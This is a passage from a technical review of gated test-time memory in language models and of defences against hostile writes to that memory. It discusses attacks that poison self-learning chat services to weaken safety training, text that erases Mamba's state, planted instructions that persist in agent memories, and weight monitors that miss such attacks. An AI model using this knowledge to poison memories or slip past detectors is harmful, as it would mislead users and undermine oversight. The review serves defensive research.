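loss = α × (next-token loss on the events) + β × (loss on the answers to later questions)

Each question goes into a temporary branch of the text that is discarded after the answer is scored, so the main text never contains the answers. The gradient of the answer loss flows back through all the memory updates since the fact appeared, so it can change how the slow weights write, protect and read out the fact. Half of the delayed questions for DeltaNet concern facts that stayed the same, and the rest concern facts that changed, for which only the latest value counts as correct.

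Kim and Kothari report gains for DeltaNet, the multi-layer memory, and RWKV-7, which uses a more general form of the delta rule. Compared with training on the events alone, RWKV-7's BABILong score rose from 22.6% to 27.2%, and its score for finding a single hidden item rose from 68.8% to 75.8%.

The benefits were uneven. At 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet's score for following a chain of variable assignments rose from 8.0% to 22.4%, but its score for retrieving several values stored under one key fell from 20.0% to 14.5%. Each test had only 50 examples, and each training method had one run. Kim and Kothari also report mixed results from experiments on question timing, so they don't claim that late questions work better than immediate ones.

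The training text was an orderly series of game events, which gives a model no practice with noise. A designer could easily add log files and corrupted pages, along with passwords and booking references, and ask questions only about the passwords and references. Ignoring every random string would then lower the model's score, and so would storing all of them, since the memory has limited room. Training would therefore favor slow weights that use the surrounding words to identify which random strings are worth keeping.

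### When surprise can stand in for usefulness

Sorokin and colleagues give a formula for how much a memory could help with a prediction. Let y be the thing to predict, x the information available locally, and m a perfect memory of everything earlier. Then

I(y; m | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | m, x)

H is entropy, so H(y | x) is the uncertainty about y without the memory m, and H(y | m, x) is the uncertainty that remains with it. Their difference, the conditional mutual information I, is the uncertainty that the memory removes.

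Suppose a user stated a password of random lowercase letters an hour ago and the model now has to repeat it. Remembering the password reduces the uncertainty about each letter from 4.7 bits to zero, so the memory's usefulness is 4.7 bits per letter. Its usefulness for predicting a new random string is zero, because the uncertainty stays at 4.7 bits per letter.

A learner rarely has a perfect memory to compare with, so MemUP ranks moments by H(y | x) alone. Sorokin and colleagues say this works if a perfect memory would remove nearly all the uncertainty, or if the uncertainty that remains is about the same at every moment. If neither holds, the ranking can be wrong. For example, if one moment has 5 bits of uncertainty and memory removes only 0.5, while another has 3 bits and memory removes 2.5, ranking by surprise puts the less useful moment first.

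MemUP trained its memory successfully in a 1,000-step corridor where the final reward depended on a hint at the start. A version that picked moments at random failed in most runs. Adding random rewards violated the conditions and slowed learning. Ordinary text also violates them because it mixes predictable prose with names, numbers and identifiers.

The formula also scores the moment when the memory is needed, which usually comes after the moment when it should be written. MemUP handles this by training the memory to predict the later event, so the gradient trains it to store what that prediction needs. A gate that writes while reading has to decide before that event is available.

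### A gate based on long-range context

*Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* estimates usefulness for text that the model has already read in full. The method, GDWM, splits the text into chunks of 1,024 tokens. For each token, it compares the probability that the model gives with the whole preceding text available to the probability with only the last 512 tokens. A chunk's score is the average of

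|log P(token | all earlier text) − log P(token | last 512 tokens)|

The full text takes the place of Sorokin and colleagues' perfect memory. The average would estimate the same quantity as their formula if the absolute value were removed and the probabilities were accurate.

GDWM then trains a small set of added weights on the text, with a limited number of gradient steps. It gives every chunk one step and divides the rest in proportion to e raised to each chunk's score. If there are fewer steps than chunks, only the highest-scoring chunks get one. The comparison method, qTTT, trains on positions drawn evenly from the whole text. The table shows average scores on six tasks, mostly summarizing long documents and answering questions about them.

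| Model | qTTT, 8 steps | qTTT, 32 steps | GDWM, 8 steps | GDWM, 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.0 | 38.7 | 38.1 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.1 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 43.2 |

GDWM with 8 steps roughly matched qTTT with 32 steps and took 39% less time on the 4-billion-parameter model. The gains were largest where a few sections held most of the relevant information.

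It is less clear that the usefulness score caused GDWM's gains. In tests on three tasks with the smallest model, replacing the usefulness score with uniform sampling lowered performance by 20.4%. But that version's results are identical to those of qTTT with 8 steps on all three tasks, and qTTT also lacks GDWM's division into chunks. Sampling without chunks lowered performance by 30.0%, so chunking could account for much of the gain. Removing the rule that each chunk gets at least one step also lowered performance on questions that combine several facts, from 27.0 to 15.0.

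The way GDWM divides its budget also limits the effect of the scores. If a text has three chunks with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, GDWM divides 8 steps into 2, 3 and 3, which is close to even. At the maximum length of 32,768 tokens there are 32 chunks, so a budget of 32 steps gives each chunk one step and the scores have no effect. The texts in one of the six tasks average about 49,000 words, so most of them should reach that maximum. GDWM with 32 steps still beat qTTT on that task by 0.6 to 1.8 points, presumably for some reason other than the scores.

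The experiments did not include surprisal as an alternative gate, so the practical advantage of gating on the difference in log probability instead is unmeasured. The only argument against surprisal is theoretical, that it would waste updates on random names and numbers, which the difference in log probability should leave out.

### Testing the score on facts, noise and falsehoods

The argument is right about noise that occurs once, but a fact that occurs once also gets a score close to zero. Distant context doesn't help to predict either the fact or a corrupted file, so the two probabilities are about equal in both cases.

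The table gives the surprisal in nats for four cases. The letters are random and lowercase, one per token. For the meeting, the last 512 tokens don't mention the day, so the local prediction gives each day of the week a probability of 1/7. The earlier text gave the day as Tuesday, so the full prediction gives Tuesday 94% and every other day 1%.

| Token | Surprisal with local text | Surprisal with full text | Score | Score if only improvements count |
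|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of a password, first mention | 3.26 | 3.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Letter of a random string, repeated much later | 3.26 | About 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| "Tuesday", repeated | 1.95 | 0.06 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| "Thursday", contradicting the earlier text | 1.95 | 4.61 | 2.66 | 0 |

A password therefore scores zero when the user first gives it. It scores highly only when it comes up again, and by then the user may already have needed it. A session identifier that recurs throughout a log file also scores highly, even if nobody ever asks about it.

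Taking the absolute value gives a contradiction a higher score than a true repetition. The paper argues that conflicts mark places where the model needs to adjust, and reports that counting only improvements lowered performance by 3–5%. This reasoning may well hold for trusted documents, but when a web page gives a false date, the absolute value directs more training towards the falsehood. Counting only improvements would avoid this, but it would also give a genuine correction a score of zero.

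Averaging over a chunk hides most single tokens, whether true or false. One contradictory weekday adds only 0.003 to the score of a 1,024-token chunk. But a long log full of recurring identifiers can raise the score of a whole chunk. Suppose a text has five chunks, four with a score of 0.2 and one, filled by such a log, with a score of 3.2. With a budget of 8 steps, GDWM gives each chunk one step and the log the remaining three. In a 32-chunk text, eight chunks of log could take all eight steps and leave none for the other 24.

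### Predicting what will be useful

GDWM doesn't transfer directly to a memory that replaces attention, because its score needs a model that can already use the distant text, and such a memory is supposed to provide that ability. If the memory has lost a fact, the full-context prediction is no better than the local one, so the score won't reflect the fact's importance. A hybrid with attention over the whole text, such as the Qwen models, could calculate the score, though this would require a second prediction for each chunk. But GDWM also keeps attention's full record of the text while it answers, so its results show that extra training helps a model use text it still has, but leave open whether a memory would retain the right things without that record.

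As with learning progress, the difficulty is timing, because the memory has to write before the question that makes a booking reference useful arrives. The question is available during training, which makes delayed supervision the more promising way to use usefulness as a signal, even though Kim and Kothari haven't yet shown that the delay itself helps or that the method protects against noise. The trained gates would estimate usefulness from context, giving a large step size to random characters after "your booking reference is" and a small one to the same characters in the middle of a log. This requires no extra computation after training.

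A gate that relies on context is easy to mislead, like the other learned gates. A web page can introduce worthless text with the same words that normally introduce a booking reference. Training on revised facts could make a false meeting date more likely to replace the true one, because in Kim and Kothari's data the latest value is always correct. To treat the two dates differently, the memory would need a record of who supplied each one.

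## Checking, isolating and undoing writes

Curiosity researchers had little reason to develop ways of checking observations or undoing what an agent had learned from them, because a noisy television isn't designed to mislead the agent. People who write text for a language model to read may well want to mislead it. Some protections against them operate outside the write gate, by inspecting the text or the memory, or by limiting how far a bad write spreads and how long it lasts.

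### Can a model check what surprised it?

*Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) describes a system that lets a model train on the documents it reads. The system flags passages whose average surprisal per token is above 1.65 nats. The model then generates questions about each flagged passage, answers them, and trains on the answers that pass.

The main test used 60 passages about science. Twenty covered things the model already knew, 20 reported real discoveries made after its training, and 20 were plausible fabrications, for instance with a mechanism swapped or a number exaggerated.

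Autolearn flagged all 40 unfamiliar passages and none of the familiar ones, but discoveries and fabrications had almost the same surprisal. Their averages were 0.12 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d), compared with 3.52 for familiar and unfamiliar passages. If both groups follow bell curves, using surprisal to tell a random discovery from a random fabrication would work about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

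To check a passage, the model writes a chain of questions and answers about it, with more questions for more surprising passages. Some questions cover background facts, while others cover whether a specific causal step is possible or what would follow if the passage were true. The model then judges each answer without the passage in its context. The chain ends if an answer about a causal step or a consequence fails. The number of answers that passed, k, measures how well the passage withstood the check.

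| Passages | Average share of the chain passed | Passed the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | 0.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Fabrications | 0.79 | 13 of 19 |

Choi left one fabrication out of this comparison because its topic overlapped with a familiar passage. Every passage had at least one answer that passed the check, so all of them contributed to the training data. That data also included the original text of all 40 flagged passages. The check was also erratic, and one passage passed one of two questions in one run and all 18 in another.

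The last stage adjusts the strength of training through β₂, a setting of the AdamW optimiser that controls how quickly it adapts to new gradients:

β₂ = 0.999 · rᵏ

With r = 0.999, a passage that passes more questions gets a slightly lower β₂, which should strengthen learning. In a chain of ten questions, the average discovery would get a β₂ of 0.9908 and the average fabrication 0.9911. Choi found no detectable benefit from this adjustment. The model answered 31.1% of sampled questions about the discoveries correctly with or without it, up from 26.9% before training.

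Training on the fabrications did no measurable harm. The model's score on direct questions about them stayed at 42.1% at the lowest learning rate and rose to about 50% at a higher one. But each question was worth about five points, so this is weak evidence.

The check fails because the model compares a passage with the same knowledge that failed to predict it. The model can catch a claim that contradicts established science, but it has little basis for judging a coherent claim about something new. Choi acknowledges that a model with systematically wrong beliefs will approve errors that fit them, and suggests using several models. This could help with scientific claims, but adding models won't help check the date of a user's meeting, which can't be worked out from general knowledge.

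Autolearn also records a *drop ratio* for each flagged passage, which is the relative fall in surprisal from its first third to its last third. Taking the first third as the baseline, the ratio is 0.4 for an article whose surprisal falls from 3 nats to 1.8, and about zero for random letters. The ratio measures a form of learning progress on fresh text and needs no extra pass through the model.

Choi doesn't report using the drop ratio as a filter. Such a filter could plausibly exclude corrupted files, but a fabrication also becomes easier to predict once its subject is clear, and a password is too short to show a trend.

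### Screening text and monitoring weights

In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards for a chat service that learns from its users' messages. The service used Hu and colleagues' method, which trains most strongly on text the model predicts poorly, and kept the added weights until the session ended. Feng and Qu's team ran 100 hostile sessions meant to weaken the model's safety training.

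A surprisal threshold excluded at most 2% of the hostile messages. A separate safety classifier flagged all 100 sessions before the final request, but on average it raised its first alarm at about the seventh of twelve messages. A service that checked each message before learning from it would therefore still have learned from several earlier ones. The service would need to discard the added weights as well as end the session.

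Monitoring the weights worked badly. The monitor, adapted from Antonelli and colleagues, checked whether updates made a fixed set of harmful answers more predictable. Comparing the weights before and after a session caught none of the 73 successful attacks on one model. Checking every update separately flagged 80% of hostile sessions, but also 81% of ordinary ones. Feng and colleagues explain that the updates mainly affected the request each session was building towards, so they had little measurable effect on a fixed set of other requests.

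Screening worked because the messages contained recognisably harmful content. A false meeting date doesn't.

### Detecting an erased state

Two detectors look for text that makes Mamba forget what it read earlier. The first, *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026), reads each document with a separate Mamba model before the main model does. Memory-erasing text causes sharp spikes in the outputs of Mamba's blocks, and a classifier uses 200 measurements of those outputs to label each token as hostile or harmless.

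The test used 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: unchanged, with hostile text inserted, and with harmless text in the same places. At the document level, precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 0.992, and recall (the share of hostile documents caught) was 0.994.

*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) describes the second detector, which monitors the *spectral radius*. In Mamba, this is the largest share of any part of the old state that survives one token. At a radius of 0.98, up to 82% can survive ten tokens, while at 0.32 at most about 0.001% can. In one experiment, hostile text lowered the average radius from 0.98 to 0.32, and accuracy on a recall task fell from 72.3% to 19.8%. The detector combines measurements from all 24 layers of a small Mamba model and blocks the input if they look abnormal. Running it slows text generation by about 15%.

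The table compares detection rates. CLASP's false-alarm rates follow from its precision and recall, given that a third of the documents were hostile.

| Detector | Test | Hostile texts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLASP | Same hostile texts as in training, different résumés | 99.4% | 0.4% |
| CLASP | Least familiar group of hostile texts | 82.6% | 9.2% |
| SpectralGuard | Attacker unaware of the detector | 98% | 6% |
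| SpectralGuard | Attacker imitates normal measurements | 80% | 10% |
| SpectralGuard, one layer only | Attacker unaware of the detector | 70% | 67% |

Even with CLASP's best result, about four in five alarms would be false if only one résumé in 1,000 contained hostile text. Semicolons, dashes and the word "I" often caused errors, and Le Mercier and colleagues recommend human review because such patterns may correlate with a person's background or writing style. They chose the best alarm threshold for each test, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse. They didn't test an attacker who knew about CLASP. At CLASP's reported speed, scanning a million tokens would take about 16 minutes.

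A more basic problem with SpectralGuard's results is that the classifier may have learned to recognise scrambled prose more than a collapsing memory. The ordinary prompts came from Wikipedia, while the hostile ones consisted of shuffled words, and the average radius in the first layer was nearly identical for the two (0.9086 and 0.9090). Bonetto also assumes that any effective attack must reduce the radius, but acknowledges that this is unproven.

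That assumption is false for a delta-rule memory. The delta update doesn't change content stored under keys perpendicular to the one being written, so the spectral radius, the largest share of content that survives a write, stays at 1 or at the value set by the forget gate. Noise can therefore erase a fact without changing the spectral radius. Measuring the radius could still help detect text that triggers the forget gate in Gated DeltaNet.

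### Resetting and isolating memory

Clearing the fast weights between texts removes everything a hostile text wrote to them. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) distinguishes ordinary inference, which usually leaves a system unchanged after it answers a query, from learning that affects later behaviour. Clearing the weights puts a test-time memory in the first category, but it also erases the user's facts.

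It also doesn't help within the text the model is currently reading, which may be a million tokens long. Research on image classifiers that adapt during use has examined resets partway through. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that regular full resets erase useful learning along with accumulated errors. It proposes resetting when predictions concentrate on too few classes, starting with the layers nearest the output. Highly repetitive text might be a similar warning sign in a language model, but a planted falsehood would not produce it.

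The harm from resetting also depends on whether old conditions return. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) gives the example of a car that adapts to night driving and resets during the day, so the next night it can't reuse what it learned. A long agent session that keeps returning to the same project has the same problem.

Keeping a separate memory for each user limits the harm from a bad write to that user. It doesn't protect them from a hostile web page, whose effects could last across all their later sessions if the company saves the memory. The isolation also ends if the company trains shared weights on many users' memories.

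### Rolling back

Snapshots let a company undo recent writes without clearing the whole memory. A snapshot takes up little space if the memory has a fixed size. A 128-by-128 matrix needs about 33 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so a model with 36 memory layers and 32 of these matrices in each would need about 38 megabytes per snapshot. Saving one every 10,000 tokens would take 3.8 gigabytes over a million tokens.

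Undoing a single write is harder. In linear attention without forgetting, writes add up, so a layer could subtract the bad one. In a delta-rule memory, however, every later correction under an overlapping key depends on what the bad write stored, so the model would have to restore a snapshot from before that write and reread everything after the snapshot except the hostile passage.

Someone also has to notice the problem. One option is to compare the current memory with an older snapshot on new text. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that, for deployed models generally, the comparison data may be changing, and the same change may have corrupted the new version. A page that repeated a false date would bias this comparison just as it would bias a trial write.

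Undoing a write means restoring more than the fast weights. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back a model and everything it depends on as one unit. Feng and colleagues tested a partial rollback, restoring one model's original weights but keeping the conversation it had produced while learning. The attack then succeeded at least once in ten tries for 80% of the requests, compared with 85% without the reset and 67% when the model had never learned from the messages.

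| A bad write lasts for | What the company must restore | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| One text | Fast weights and attention's record of the text | Time spent rereading |
| One user | That user's saved memory and affected transcripts | The user's later facts |
| All users | Shared weights and any models trained from them | Everyone's later updates |

Autolearn cannot undo an update after committing it. Choi suggests keeping new learning in small added weights, which a company can remove until it merges them into the main model. The sleep framework would make removal harder, because consolidation could copy a falsehood into slower weights.

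### Restricting writes by source

A stricter policy would let a model read web pages but not update its memory from them. Feng and colleagues provide some evidence that this would help. They measured the share of requests for which the attack succeeded at least once in ten tries. When the model learned from the hostile messages, that share rose by 16 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. When it answered the same messages but learned from other text, the share was within 11 points of its level without learning.

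This requires another way to use the page, such as attention, because a model with only a fast-weight memory would lose the page almost immediately if the write were blocked. But attention can leak information from the page into the vectors of later tokens. If the user then asks about the page, the memory may store some of its content while processing the user's own words. A complete ban would also block a genuine change of date along with a false one.

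A model could instead use separate memories for trusted and untrusted text. The web page's date would then go into the untrusted memory without overwriting the date from the user's calendar. The model would still have to learn which memory to rely on for which questions.

### Pulling fast weights back to an anchor

Ma and colleagues limit how far fast weights can drift in their 3D scene model. After each chunk, their method moves each weight part of the way back towards a reference value, called an anchor:

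w_new = w′ − λF(w′ − w*)

Here w′ is the weight after the ordinary update, w* is its anchor, λ sets the overall strength of the pull toward the anchor, and F estimates the weight's importance. For example, with an anchor of 1, an updated weight of 3 and a λF of 0.25, the final weight is 2.5.

The method estimates F from the size of recent updates, so it should pull hardest on weights that noise keeps changing. But a weight that stored a single fact long ago has a low F, so the method gives it little protection from later writes.

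The choice of anchor greatly affects image quality. The table shows the quality when the model processed each scene in four chunks. An increase of 3 decibels halves the squared error.

| Anchor | Image quality |
|---|---|
| None | 26.9 dB |
| Weights at the start of the current chunk | 27.0 dB |
| Initial weights | 28.3 dB |
| Moving average of past weights | 29.8–30.0 dB |

These results come from reconstruction experiments that didn't include language or hostile input. The moving average worked best but would be vulnerable to a patient attacker. If the anchor moves 10% of the way towards the current weights after each chunk, holding a weight at a bad value for seven chunks moves its anchor just over halfway to that value.

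A fixed anchor limits the total damage. Suppose hostile text pushes a weight 0.1 further from the anchor with each chunk, and the method then removes 10% of the weight's distance from the anchor. The weight settles 0.9 from the anchor, however long the attack continues. The same correction would also weaken a true fact by 10% per chunk. A fixed anchor therefore suits lasting weights that should change slowly, with a trusted earlier version of those weights as the anchor. In the memory for a single text, it would erase the facts the user had just supplied.

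### Storing surprising items separately

The two systems in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) store each surprising item as a separate entry, which avoids overwriting. The first learned 1,000 image classes in 50 successive groups and periodically trained a slower classifier on its stored examples. Compared with storing every example, storing only the surprising ones halved the storage and gave similar accuracy on the oldest groups (84.2% versus 83.7%). Each result comes from a single run.

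A list of separate entries can still fill up. With room for 1,000 tokens and a 95th-percentile surprise threshold, it fills after about 20,000 tokens of any text. It must then grow, delete something or move its contents elsewhere. Losing old entries can hurt accuracy. Mouchon found that when a version rehearsed only the five most recent groups, accuracy on the oldest groups fell to 41.2%, worse than with no rehearsal. A flood of surprising junk could push out old entries in much the same way.

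Storing an entry doesn't guarantee that the model can retrieve it correctly either. SR-TTT's cache, for example, couldn't put stored digits in order. Storing an entry also doesn't make it true. In Mouchon's second system, which answers questions about images and text, stored facts override what the model had already learned. This lets users correct the model's mistakes, but a false entry would override what it had learned in the same way. In agents that store memories as text, planted instructions can also cause lasting harm. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) found that such instructions could affect later sessions in all five of the text-memory systems it tested.

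The main advantage of a list over fast weights is that each entry can record its source. A list could hold both meeting dates, one from the user's calendar and one from a web page, and the model could use the calendar's. If the page later proved malicious, the company could delete the entries from that page without changing the others. The company would also need to limit how many entries each source could add, or one long page could fill the list.
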